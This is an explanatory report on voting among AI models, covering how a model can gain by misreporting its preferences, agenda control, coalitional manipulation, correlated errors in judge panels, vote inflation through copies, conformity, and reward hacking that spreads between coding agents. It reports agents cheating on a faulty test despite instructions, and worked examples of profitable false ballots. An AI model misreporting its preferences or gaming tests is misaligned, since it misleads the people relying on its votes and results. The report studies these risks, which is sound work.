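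## How a model can gain by misreporting its preferences

A voting rule can only use the preferences that voters report, so a model that knows the rule and has some idea of the other ballots can sometimes get a result it prefers by misreporting its own. Nearly every voting rule allows this for some combination of ballots, including Copeland's rule, the Borda count, Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries, but some rules make it much harder than others. In experiments where the benefit was easy to see, language models have misreported preferences that researchers assigned to them. There is little evidence about whether they would misreport their own preferences.

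### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting, whatever the other ballots are. Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof, because a vote for the option a voter likes less can only help that option win. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no rule is strategy-proof if it meets the following conditions.

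- It always picks exactly one winner and does not use chance.
- Voters may have any ranking of the options.
- At least three options can win, given suitable ballots.
- No voter is a dictator, who always gets the option they like best among those that can win.

Under any such rule, there is at least one profile in which some voter does better by submitting a false ballot. The theorem does not establish how common these profiles are or how easily a voter can recognise one.

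The theorem is about rankings, but it also affects rules that accept cyclic ballots. Such a rule must still handle profiles that contain only rankings. The theorem applies to those profiles if the rule picks an option whenever every voter puts it first, and no voter dictates the result. Allowing cycles as well only gives voters more false ballots to choose from.

A voter with a ranking gains by misreporting if the new winner is higher in that ranking. The meaning of "gain" is less obvious when a voter's preferences are cyclic, but the natural definition is that the voter gains if it prefers the new winner to the old one when comparing the two directly. By that definition, a model with a cycle over three options always has a motive to misreport, because it prefers another option to whichever one wins.

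### Misreports in the running example

In the running example, model 1 chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Model 2 ranks the options A, B, C, and model 3 ranks them B, C, A. Under the Borda count, which adds up the pairwise choices each option wins, B wins with 4 points. Model 2 prefers A. It can't give A more points, since A is already first on its ballot, but it can take a point from B by ranking B last. All three options then tie with 3 points, and A wins if the rule breaks ties alphabetically.

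| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 3 | 4 | 2 | B |
| Model 2 reports A, C, B | 3 | 3 | 3 | A, on the tie-break |
| Model 2 reports A, C, B and model 3 reports C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 4 | C |

The last row shows what can happen if model 3 expects the misreport. A is its worst option, and it can no longer make B win, so its best reply is to put C first. C then wins, although all three models prefer B to C.

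Whether model 2 gains depends on how the rule breaks ties. If the rule picked the winner of a tie at random, model 2 would trade a certain B for an equal chance of each option. It would gain only if it prefers A to B more strongly than it prefers B to C.

Model 1 can also gain by reporting the ranking A, C, B. A then wins outright with 4 points to B's 3, and model 1 prefers A to B, the result of its honest ballot. But it also prefers C to A. If ties went to C instead, model 1 could make C win by reporting C, A, B, which would leave all three options on 3 points. It prefers B to C, however, so it would then do better with its honest ballot. With that tie-break, model 1 has no best ballot, because for each of these three ballots, another gives a result it prefers.

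Under Copeland's and Kemeny's rules with an alphabetical tie-break, A wins on the honest ballots, and no single model can gain by changing its ballot. On other profiles, a voter can gain by misreporting under the same rules. In Condorcet's example, the tie-break also elects A, the last choice of the voter with the ranking B, C, A. If that voter reports C, B, A, then C beats both other options by 2 to 1 and wins, so the voter gets its second choice instead of its last.

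Maximal lotteries use chance, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover them, but they aren't strategy-proof either. On the honest ballots in the running example, the lottery picks A with probability 3/5 and B and C with probability 1/5 each. If model 3 reports C, B, A, the margin of B over C falls from 3 to 1, which makes all three margins in the cycle equal. The lottery then picks each option with probability 1/3. Model 3's worst option is now less likely and both of the others are more likely, so it gains however strong its preferences are.

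### Why pairwise ballots give more room for misreporting

A model that compares five options makes ten pairwise choices, so it can submit 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different ballots without ties. Only 120 of them are rankings. With ten options there are about 35 trillion pairwise ballots and 3.6 million rankings.

Some of the extra ballots are useful even to a voter whose real preferences form a ranking. Suppose three models rank four options as follows:

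- B, C, A, D
- C, D, A, B
- D, B, A, C

Under the Borda count, these ballots give A 3 points and each of the other options 5. A fourth model ranks the options A, B, C, D. If it reports this ranking honestly, B wins with 7 points to A's 6. No ranking would make A win, because A needs first place on the ballot, and whichever option comes second then reaches 7. But the fourth model can report that it prefers A to everything else, B to C, C to D, and D to B. This cycle gives B, C and D one point each, so all four options finish on 6 and A wins an alphabetical tie-break.

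A cycle on a ballot may be a misreport by a model that has a clear ranking. A designer can prevent this by accepting only rankings, but a model with cyclic preferences then has no honest ballot to submit. Ballots that record choice frequencies also let a model exaggerate. A model that would otherwise pick C over A 55 per cent of the time can pick C every time and so have more influence on that comparison.

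### Control of the agenda

Some groups vote on two options at a time and drop the loser. With the running example's ballots, the winner depends entirely on the order of the votes.

| First vote | Result | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A, 2 to 1 | A against C | C, 2 to 1 |
| B against C | B, 3 to 0 | B against A | A, 2 to 1 |
| C against A | C, 2 to 1 | C against B | B, 3 to 0 |

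The option held back until the second vote always wins. Whoever sets the agenda, such as an agent that plans the work of a team, can therefore choose the result without changing any ballot. When there is a Condorcet winner, this power disappears, because that option wins every vote it enters.

Voters can sometimes defend themselves by misreporting. Suppose the agenda puts A against B first, so that C will win. If model 2 votes for B in the first round despite preferring A, B wins that round 2 to 1 and goes on to beat C 3 to 0. Model 2 gets its second choice instead of its last. The other two models also prefer B to C, so the false vote leaves every model better off. The misreports under the Borda count, by contrast, ended with C winning.

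Drawing the order at random stops the agenda-setter from choosing it, but gives each option in the running example, including C, a one-in-three chance of winning. A better remedy is to collect all the pairwise choices at once and apply a rule such as Copeland's or Kemeny's. Someone must still choose which options to list, and that choice can change the winner under the Borda count.

### Gibbard's random dictatorship

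Gibbard later studied rules that use chance. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no misreport can raise a voter's expected utility. In 1977 he proved that, when there are at least three options, the only strategy-proof rules that always pick an option if every voter puts it first are random dictatorships. A random dictatorship draws one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and picks that voter's favourite.

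Honesty is safe under a random dictatorship because a ballot matters only if the rule draws it, and the voter then gets whatever the ballot ranks first. A voter has no reason to move a strong rival down the list, because only first place counts.

Model 1, however, has no favourite. If the draw selects model 1, the designer has several options, each with a drawback.

- Ask it to name a single option. Whichever one it names, it prefers another, so it could always have done better with a different answer.
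- Ask it to choose between two options and then between the winner and the third. Whoever sets the order then decides the result whenever the draw selects model 1.
- Leave it out and draw again. A and B then win with probability 1/2 each, but a model loses its vote for having a cycle.
- Give each option an equal chance. The overall probabilities are then 4/9 for A, 4/9 for B and 1/9 for C.

The equal-chance lottery fits best with the theory of Brandl and Brandt, in which model 1 likes no other lottery better and so cannot gain by asking for one. But it still gives some probability to C, even though every model prefers B to C.

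Random dictatorship also wastes information. If the options have a true order and each answer is correct with probability 3/4, randomly choosing model 2 or 3 to decide finds the best option 47 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the Borda count. The rule also can't select a compromise option that every voter ranks second. A designer would accept these drawbacks only where misreporting is a serious risk and the decision is minor or recurs often enough for the effects of chance to average out.

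### How hard it is to find a useful misreport

Almost every rule is open to misreporting in principle, so it matters how often a voter can find a false ballot that helps. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) trained more than 100,000 small, simple neural networks (not language models) to vote dishonestly. The networks came in 26 sizes, and each was trained for one rule and one size of election. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options, which is about the size of a panel of AI models.

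Each network received one voter's utilities for the options and limited information about the election, such as which option would win if everyone voted honestly. It then chose a ranking to submit. The researchers measured how much expected utility this ranking gained over the honest one, as a share of the utility difference between the voter's best and worst options. They compared this with the gain of an ideal manipulator that knew every ballot.

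Networks usually needed to know only which option beats which by majority to gain by misreporting their preferences. With two of the three methods for generating voters' preferences, large enough networks learned to profit from that information under all eight voting rules. Knowing the exact margins added little, except under the Borda count and a related rule. If a team of agents votes repeatedly and publishes the results, a member may therefore be able to work out how to misreport next time, even if the results show only which option beat which.

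The gain varied greatly between rules. Holliday and colleagues found the Borda count highly manipulable, even for networks with limited information. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, was harder for the networks to exploit, although an ideal manipulator could still gain a good deal. Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant rules overall. Minimax picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Split Cycle ignores the smallest majority in every cycle and picks the options left undefeated.

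In the third method for generating preferences, the researchers placed voters and options at random on a plane, and voters preferred nearby options. With these preferences, even the best networks could not learn to gain by misreporting under minimax or Split Cycle. Majority cycles are rare in this setting, so the result may not apply to panels whose members have cyclic preferences.

Under Stable Voting, a refinement of Split Cycle, a single voter could gain very little among 11 voters but more among 10, because an even number of voters allows exact ties, which one ballot can break. An odd-sized panel may therefore be slightly safer. With more options, an ideal manipulator could gain more by misreporting, but the networks captured a smaller share of the possible gain as the options increased from three to six.

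### Groups that misreport together

Models can do more damage when they coordinate. Suppose five of nine models rank three options in the order A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, A, C. Under the Borda count, A wins by 14 points to 13. If two of the four report B, C, A instead, A's total falls to 12 and B wins.

Minimax still chooses A, even if all four misreport. They can reduce the number of models that choose A over C, but not below five, because the other five models are honest. They cannot raise the number that choose B over A, because all four already do. A therefore wins both its comparisons by at least 5 to 4.

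*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) generalises this reasoning to all the standard rules for ranked ballots. A profile is open to manipulation if some group of voters could change their ballots and elect an option that every member of the group prefers to the honest winner. In Durand's model of the electorate, each voter has the same fixed ranking with probability θ, the model's only parameter, and otherwise a ranking drawn at random, so a higher θ means more agreement.

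Each rule has a threshold. As the number of voters grows, the probability that a profile is open to manipulation approaches 1 if θ is below the threshold and 0 if it is above. A lower threshold is therefore better. With *m* options, the thresholds are:

| Rule | Threshold for θ | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax, ranked pairs | 1/7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
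| Kemeny | (*m* − 2)/(4*m* − 5) | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Plurality | (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2) | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Copeland | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Borda | (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 |

With ten options, the Borda count is safe only if nearly three-quarters of the voters share a ranking. Durand tested the rules on real data, using more than 11,000 profiles derived from Netflix ratings and about 10,000 derived from political elections, and found nearly the same order of resistance to manipulation. In the Netflix data, groups could manipulate instant runoff in fewer than 12 per cent of profiles, whatever the number of options.

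These profiles all had at least 1,000 voters, and the thresholds describe what happens as electorates grow, so a panel of five or nine models can easily behave differently. The voters also had rankings, whereas model 1's ballot has no first choice, so instant runoff cannot count it. Minimax and ranked pairs need only the pairwise totals. Both resisted misreporting by groups well, and minimax also did well against the single voters that Holliday and colleagues studied. These two methods are therefore the better-supported choice for a designer who expects both cycles and misreporting, although nobody has tested them on both at once.

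Models from one developer, or copies of one model, could form such a group without communicating, because they may respond to the same situation with the same false ballot. But models that mostly agree produce a strong winner, which makes their profile harder to manipulate.

### Experiments with language models

Few researchers have checked whether language models misreport their preferences. The most informative experiment concerns matching, in which participants rank places such as jobs or schools and a central procedure assigns each participant a place. Matching differs from voting because each participant gets a separate result instead of sharing a common decision, but the incentive to submit a false ranking is similar.

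Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the roles of five applicants competing for five places. The researchers assigned each applicant a true ranking and told it everyone else's preferences, which makes misreporting as easy as possible. They ran each setting 100 times and counted how often applicants submitted their true rankings under five procedures:

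- Random serial dictatorship puts applicants in a random order, and each takes the best remaining place. It is strategy-proof.
- Deferred acceptance lets applicants apply down their lists while each place provisionally keeps the best applicant so far. It is strategy-proof for applicants.
- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance reruns that process after removing applications that displaced someone without helping the person who made them. It gives applicants better places but isn't strategy-proof.
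- Top trading cycles lets applicants exchange their priorities for places. It is strategy-proof.
- The Boston mechanism makes each acceptance final at once. An applicant who tries for a popular place and fails may find that their second choice has gone too, so it often pays to put a safer place first.

| Procedure | Honest rankings, models | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | 40–60% |
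| Deferred acceptance* | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* | 87% | about 70% |

\* In two profiles where an applicant could gain by misreporting under the efficiency-adjusted version.

The figures for people come from earlier experiments. Hoshino and colleagues reused an earlier experiment's instructions for the two kinds of deferred acceptance, so those comparisons are fairly close. The comparison for random serial dictatorship is looser.

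The models were more honest than people, but their honesty depended on the rules. Under the Boston mechanism they misreported often, and those who did usually got a better place. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, misreports often backfired. The researchers could not tell whether the models misunderstood the procedure or reasoned too elaborately about it. The 87 per cent figure somewhat overstates the models' restraint, because only some applicants could gain by misreporting and the rest had no reason to try.

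Models also misreported under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof. Gemini's rate of honest rankings there was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, which rewards some misreports. GPT-5.2 was honest more often under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted procedure. It also misreported more when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, though the underlying problem was the same. So part of the misreporting depends on wording and confusion.

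In their reasoning, the models sometimes named the procedure and said that honesty was the best strategy, although the prompts mentioned neither. They probably learned this from published work on matching, so their honesty may not extend to a voting rule that nobody has written about.

For voting itself, *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* offers a careful test but no results from language models. Its 600 elections have five voters and three to five options, and they cover plurality, the Borda count, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's rule. In exactly half of the elections, the model's voter can gain by misreporting its preferences. A program tries every possible ballot to find which ones help and which one is best. Each election appears in four versions, with prompts that tell the model to vote according to its true preferences, to get the best winner it can, to remember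 that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

The design separates attempts to misreport from successful ones. When a gain is possible, a model may miss the opportunity, misreport without benefit, or find a helpful ballot that is not the best one. It may also misreport when no gain is possible. So far the paper gives only baselines. An honest voter never gains, by definition. A voter that submits random ballots gains in 22 per cent of the elections where a gain is possible, from 13 per cent under the Borda count to 30 per cent under instant runoff. It also submits a false ballot in 93 per cent of the elections where no gain is possible. A few successful misreports therefore prove little, since a model that gained in 13 per cent of the Borda elections where a gain is possible would be doing no better than chance.

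The plan was to collect 9,600 responses from four models, but this does not appear to have been done yet. Even a complete run would not cover models with cyclic preferences, because the test gives every voter a ranking and measures success by the winner's position in it. The program could easily check all 1,024 pairwise ballots on five options, but the scoring would need a new rule, such as counting a misreport as successful whenever the voter prefers the resulting winner to the one its honest ballot would produce.

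### Bias without strategy

A model may cast a false or unfair ballot because it overrates its own work, without trying to change the result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of such tests, which included graphic design and planning research projects. If any of these models had ranked its own attempt above work of the expected standard, it would have judged badly.

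Such a bias could badly distort a panel whose members judge one another's work, but it would not be evidence of misreporting. A model that rates its own answer highest votes honestly when it ranks that answer first. A strategy-proof rule would not correct this error of judgement, because such a rule only removes a model's incentive to misreport its judgement.

The rest of the ballot helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose a judge compares its own answer A, a strong human answer B and a weak answer C. A judge that is merely biased reports A, B, C. A judge that votes strategically to make A win under the Borda count has a reason to report A, C, B, which puts A's strongest rival last. Model 2 gained from this misreport in the running example. But one such ballot could also come from poor judgement about B and C.

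### What evidence would show intent

Stronger evidence would come from changing the effect of a misreport while keeping the options the same. Reversing the tie-break in the running example does this. With an alphabetical tie-break, model 2's false ballot A, C, B creates a three-way tie that its favourite, A, wins. With the reverse tie-break, the same ballot makes its worst option, C, win. A strategic model should therefore put C above B in the first case and B above C in the second. A model that is biased or simply rates B poorly should submit the same ballot in both cases.

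Researchers could make a similar comparison by showing a model the other ballots in some trials and hiding them in others. A model that misreports only when it can see that its vote will matter is more likely to be acting strategically than one that misreports equally often in both conditions. A strategic model's false ballots should also help it more often than random ballots would, including under an unfamiliar rule, where it cannot rely on advice it has read.

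Testing whether a model gains by misreporting requires an estimate of its honest preferences, which is difficult when the format of a question affects the answer. If researchers ask for a private opinion in one format and a vote in another, the answers could differ even if the model isn't voting strategically, so the two questions should be as alike as possible. Answers also vary at random. If a model picks B over C 75 per cent of the time when its vote cannot matter and 85 per cent of the time when it can, detecting the difference reliably takes about 250 answers in each condition. If the honest preferences form a cycle, researchers also need to state in advance which result would count as a gain, because almost any change of winner would be a gain in some comparison.

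A model's written reasoning can add to the evidence of misreporting, for example if the model works out the scores and then explains that putting B last will make A win. But a model's explanations of its own behaviour can change with how the question is framed, so this reasoning is more convincing when the model's votes also follow the incentives.

If the prompt tells the model to get the best winner it can, a false ballot shows that the model can follow that instruction, but the intention came from whoever wrote the prompt. The same applies when the researchers assign the preferences, as Hoshino and colleagues did. To show that a model misreports for its own ends, an experiment would have to use preferences the model already has and not tell it to win. Preferences among donation recipients would be a reasonable place to start, since Slama and colleagues found that these stay fairly stable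 across question formats.

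## Copied, similar and mutually influenced models

A vote can mislead even when every model reports its preferences honestly, because some ballots may not be independent. Two voters may be copies of one model, different models that make the same mistakes, or models that have seen each other's answers. Anyone who controls which models vote, or what they see before voting, can exploit this without making any model misreport.

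### Why a majority needs independent voters

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question that *n* voters answer independently, each correctly with probability *p*. For an odd *n*, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed over every *j* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* voters out of *n*. A larger group helps only if *p* is above one half. If *p* is below one half, this probability approaches 0 as the group grows. Nine voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority only 27 per cent of the time.

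The formula multiplies the voters' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent. Nine judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time are together right 90 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70 per cent of the time if they always give the same answer. If they all repeated one judge's answer on a random half of the questions and answered the rest independently, they would be right 80 per cent of the time.

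Shared errors can even make a majority worse than its members. Suppose all three judges are right on 40 per cent of questions, and exactly one is right on each of the rest, with each judge being the right one equally often. Each judge is then right 60 per cent of the time, but the majority is right only 40 per cent.

### The effective number of votes

Kohli measured the dependence between judges with a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. Averaging *k* independent measurements divides their variance by *k*. If the measurements have an average correlation ρ with one another, the variance falls less, as if there were only

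*n*(eff) = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. For judges, ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes say nothing about another's, and 1 if all the judges are wrong on exactly the same items.

In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the average correlation was 0.391, so the effective number of votes is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, for a panel of any size. Groups of five judges from the panel already had 1.96 effective votes on average.

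Judges in other panels are somewhat more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, who together provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28 per cent of comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

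The effective number of votes does not determine how accurate a majority will be. In the example of three judges whose majority is right only 40 per cent of the time, the correlation between any two judges' errors is 1/6, so the panel has 2.25 effective votes, yet its majority is less accurate than any single judge. The formula uses only the average correlation between pairs, but the majority's accuracy depends on how often more than half of the judges err together. Hossain and colleagues found that the best voting method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a smaller group does. A low effective number is therefore a useful warning, but a designer can't put it into the jury theorem to calculate the panel's accuracy.

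### Kohli's nine judges

Kohli tested the panel on 1,000 items from each of three human-labelled datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Kohli also used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge chooses between two chatbot answers, one of which was marked correct in advance.

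To estimate how well independent judges would perform, Kohli recorded how often each judge made each kind of mistake on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated judges with the same error rates voting independently.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
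| Expected accuracy of an independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Shortfall in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

On the three main datasets, the panel fell about 8 to 22 points short of an independent one. Part of this shortfall occurs because every judge finds the same items hard. When Kohli divided the items more finely, into ten levels of difficulty, 13 to 34 per cent of the shortfall disappeared, depending on the dataset. The rest is dependence that this measure of difficulty doesn't explain.

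All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items but were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Changing the prompts had little effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation between their errors and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent.

Choosing models from different developers didn't help much either. The average correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven developers had 1.93 effective votes. A larger study by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a substantially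 higher correlation for models that share a developer or base architecture, and also for models that are individually accurate. Better models may therefore be more alike in their remaining mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors also correlate with those of a different type of automated judge.

Kohli also tried to close the gap by weighting the votes. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised overall accuracy on MNLI from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent. A method that infers each judge's error rates from the votes alone closed 10.5 per cent of the gap on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI. Weights chosen to offset the correlations between judges closed 20.6 per cent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Kohli leaves out this last method as unstable and concludes that weighting closes at most 11 per cent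 of the gap and that the judges' dependence is the bottleneck.

This limit applies only to the methods Kohli tested. Giving all the weight to the best judge would close 46 per cent of the gap on SNLI, 33 per cent on AlphaNLI and 41 per cent on RewardBench. Finding the best judge requires items with known answers, but so does weighting judges by accuracy. A designer who has such items should therefore compare the panel with its best member before paying for all nine.

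### Shared mistakes and shared tastes

Most of this evidence comes from questions with a correct label, while many votes concern preferences. RewardBench judges choose between two answers, as in a preference vote, but each choice is scored as right or wrong. Kohli's result on RewardBench therefore does not show how a panel would behave on questions with no correct answer.

The labels treated as correct in the main datasets are majority opinions. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, but on average 35 per cent of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer to those items. Most of the 51 were among the items on which people disagreed most. Some of the panel's shared "errors" are therefore interpretations that a sizeable minority of people share.

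Whether a designer should discount this kind of agreement depends on whether the vote is meant to serve the voters or someone else. If models vote on which joke an audience will find funnier, they can all misjudge the audience in the same way, so dependence matters as much as it does when they vote on facts. If the ballots represent the voters' own interests, agreement is no reason to reduce anyone's weight. Nine people who want the same plan each have an interest in it, and discounting their votes for being correlated would penalise them for agreeing.

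Models seem to share many leanings on matters of opinion. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured nine models' leanings on 100 pairs of positions, such as more versus less immigration, or cats versus dogs. The leanings of most pairs of models were positively correlated, and more strongly within a model family. The researchers point to overlapping training text and similar training goals. If many models prefer A because their developers trained them towards it, a large majority for A may mainly reflect the developers' choices.

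Models can also agree because of a question's format, which Hung found shifts different models' answers together. To tell whether models share a taste or misjudge an audience in the same way, we need answers from that audience.

### Adding and excluding voters

Changing who votes can change the result even if no voter changes their ballot. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examines AI systems meant to follow the combined values of a society. Their designers must decide whose values count, how to measure those values and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to a vote, since its result would depend on the same decisions.

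A designer can give votes only to likely allies. Baum notes that several rules about who counts may each be ethically defensible, so a designer can pick the one that gives the preferred result and defend it on principle. Baum's examples come mainly from human politics, such as gerrymandering and voter suppression, but he also considers societies in which AI systems have votes. Someone could then dominate the result by copying a system onto more hardware. Copies also share weaknesses, so a single attack might change the values of all of them. Baum suggests that AI systems' vulnerability to such attacks, if severe enough, could be a reason to deny them a vote.

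Excluding a single dissenting model can determine which option is undefeated. In the running example, model 1 prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, model 2 ranks the options A, B, C, and model 3 ranks them B, C, A. Without model 3, A beats B and ties with C, so A is the only undefeated option. Without model 2, B beats C and ties with A, so B is the only undefeated option.

A designer can usually find a respectable reason for such an exclusion. In Kohli's panel, removing any one of six judges raised accuracy on MNLI, by as much as 1.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing Llama 4 Scout reduced the effective number of votes the most, so dropping an unusual judge can make a panel more uniform. To prevent exclusions aimed at a particular result, a designer can fix the membership before seeing any ballots and then publish how the result would change without each member.

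### One vote per copy, per model or per developer

If copies can vote, the designer has to decide what counts as one voter. Suppose three developers' models rank three plans:

| Developer | Models | Copies of each model | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 5 | A, C, B |
| Y | 3 | 1 | B, C, A |
| Z | 1 | 1 | C, A, B |

With one vote per copy, five of the nine voters rank A first. With one vote per model, three of the five voters rank B first. With one vote per developer, C beats both A and B by 2 to 1. The same rankings therefore produce a different Condorcet winner under each way of counting.

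Giving each copy a vote is the easiest rule to exploit, because the operator of X's model can run as many copies as the budget allows. It also reduces accuracy when there is a correct answer. If three independent models are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote among them is right 78 per cent of the time. If one of them casts three votes, it always decides the result, and accuracy falls to 70 per cent. Averages designed to withstand a corrupted minority would not help here, because the copies hold three of the five votes.

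If each model gets one vote, a developer can gain votes by releasing slightly different versions. Giving each developer one vote removes that incentive, but developers could set up subsidiaries, and Y's three models would share a single vote even when they disagree. Some closely related models from different developers would also still get separate votes, such as Llama and its offshoot Hermes in Hung's study.

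None of these units is right for every vote. When the aim is accuracy, a designer can measure how often the models make the same mistakes and ignore who developed them. Kohli found a higher correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than between OpenAI's two models, so counting by developer would have treated the more similar pair as the more independent one. When the aim is representation, the designer has to decide whether five copies of a model have five sets of interests or one, which correlations don't settle. If copies have separate memories and tasks, their interests may differ even though their weights are the same, which makes a vote per copy easier to defend. But whoever starts the copies could then add voters at will, so the number of copies would have to be limited first.

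### How models follow a majority

Models that start out with different opinions can become alike by reading one another's answers. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia published in *Science Advances*. They gave each of 50 copies of a model one of two random letters as its opinion. One at a time, the copies saw all the others' current opinions and chose again, about ten times each. Neither letter was better, and the prompt did not ask the copies to agree. Copies of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always ended in full agreement, while copies of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

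Models were less likely to follow the majority in larger groups. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, the simplest models could agree in groups of up to about 30 and the strongest in groups of up to about 1,000. Panels and teams of agents are usually far smaller than that.

Following the majority is harmless when the options are equally good, so the follow-up study by De Marzo and colleagues used positions on which models have leanings of their own. They found that a model chooses position A with a probability close to

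P(A) = ½[tanh(β(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

Here *m* is the share of the group supporting A minus the share supporting B, *h* is the model's own leaning towards A, and β is how strongly the model responds to both. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The curve is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, with the group's opinion added to the model's own.

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. When the group is evenly split, a model chooses A 60 per cent of the time. When nine-tenths of the group support B, it chooses A only 6 per cent of the time. A group that starts with most models supporting B can therefore keep supporting B, even though each model leans towards A. With β at 2, the formula predicts that this can happen whenever *h* is below about 0.27.

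Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck in this way on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. Strong leanings prevented this. For example, groups of Gemma agents always came to support renewable energy over fossil fuels, however few agents did so at the start.

De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion. On one question, 35 of them were enough to shift a group of 50 ordinary agents, which kept the new opinion after the 35 had left. The researchers say that on some other questions, a number below 10 per cent of the group's size was enough. Agents respond to the opinions they see, so even if each model gets only one vote, an attacker can influence the result with non-voting copies that join the discussion.

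These agents saw only a list of opinions, without arguments, and did not remember their own earlier choices, which probably makes conformity stronger than it would be in a real discussion. But models also follow a majority that is plainly wrong. In Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia's *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (2026), models did simple visual tasks, such as choosing which of two lines matched a third. Dolan reports that they were always right when alone but began to give wrong answers after reading that a group had chosen the wrong line, especially if the prompt called the group's members scientists or judges.

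### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also copy one another's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to write code aimed at the test and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. In the main series of experiments, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 per cent of agents who could see a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted".

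Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the team's record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label signals permission, and that the code itself demonstrates a method that works, whatever its label. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the cheat was accepted than after. Of the warned agents, 20 per cent cheated when the cheat had no label and 82 per cent when it had been accepted.

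Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. With one agent set to cheat, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

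Nobody has run this experiment with ballots, but a voting record could have a similar effect. If a team publishes every ballot next to the winner, its members can see which misreports worked and copy them. Publishing only the result, or releasing the ballots without names after a series of votes has ended, would give them less to copy but make the count harder for outsiders to check.

### Voting before or after discussion

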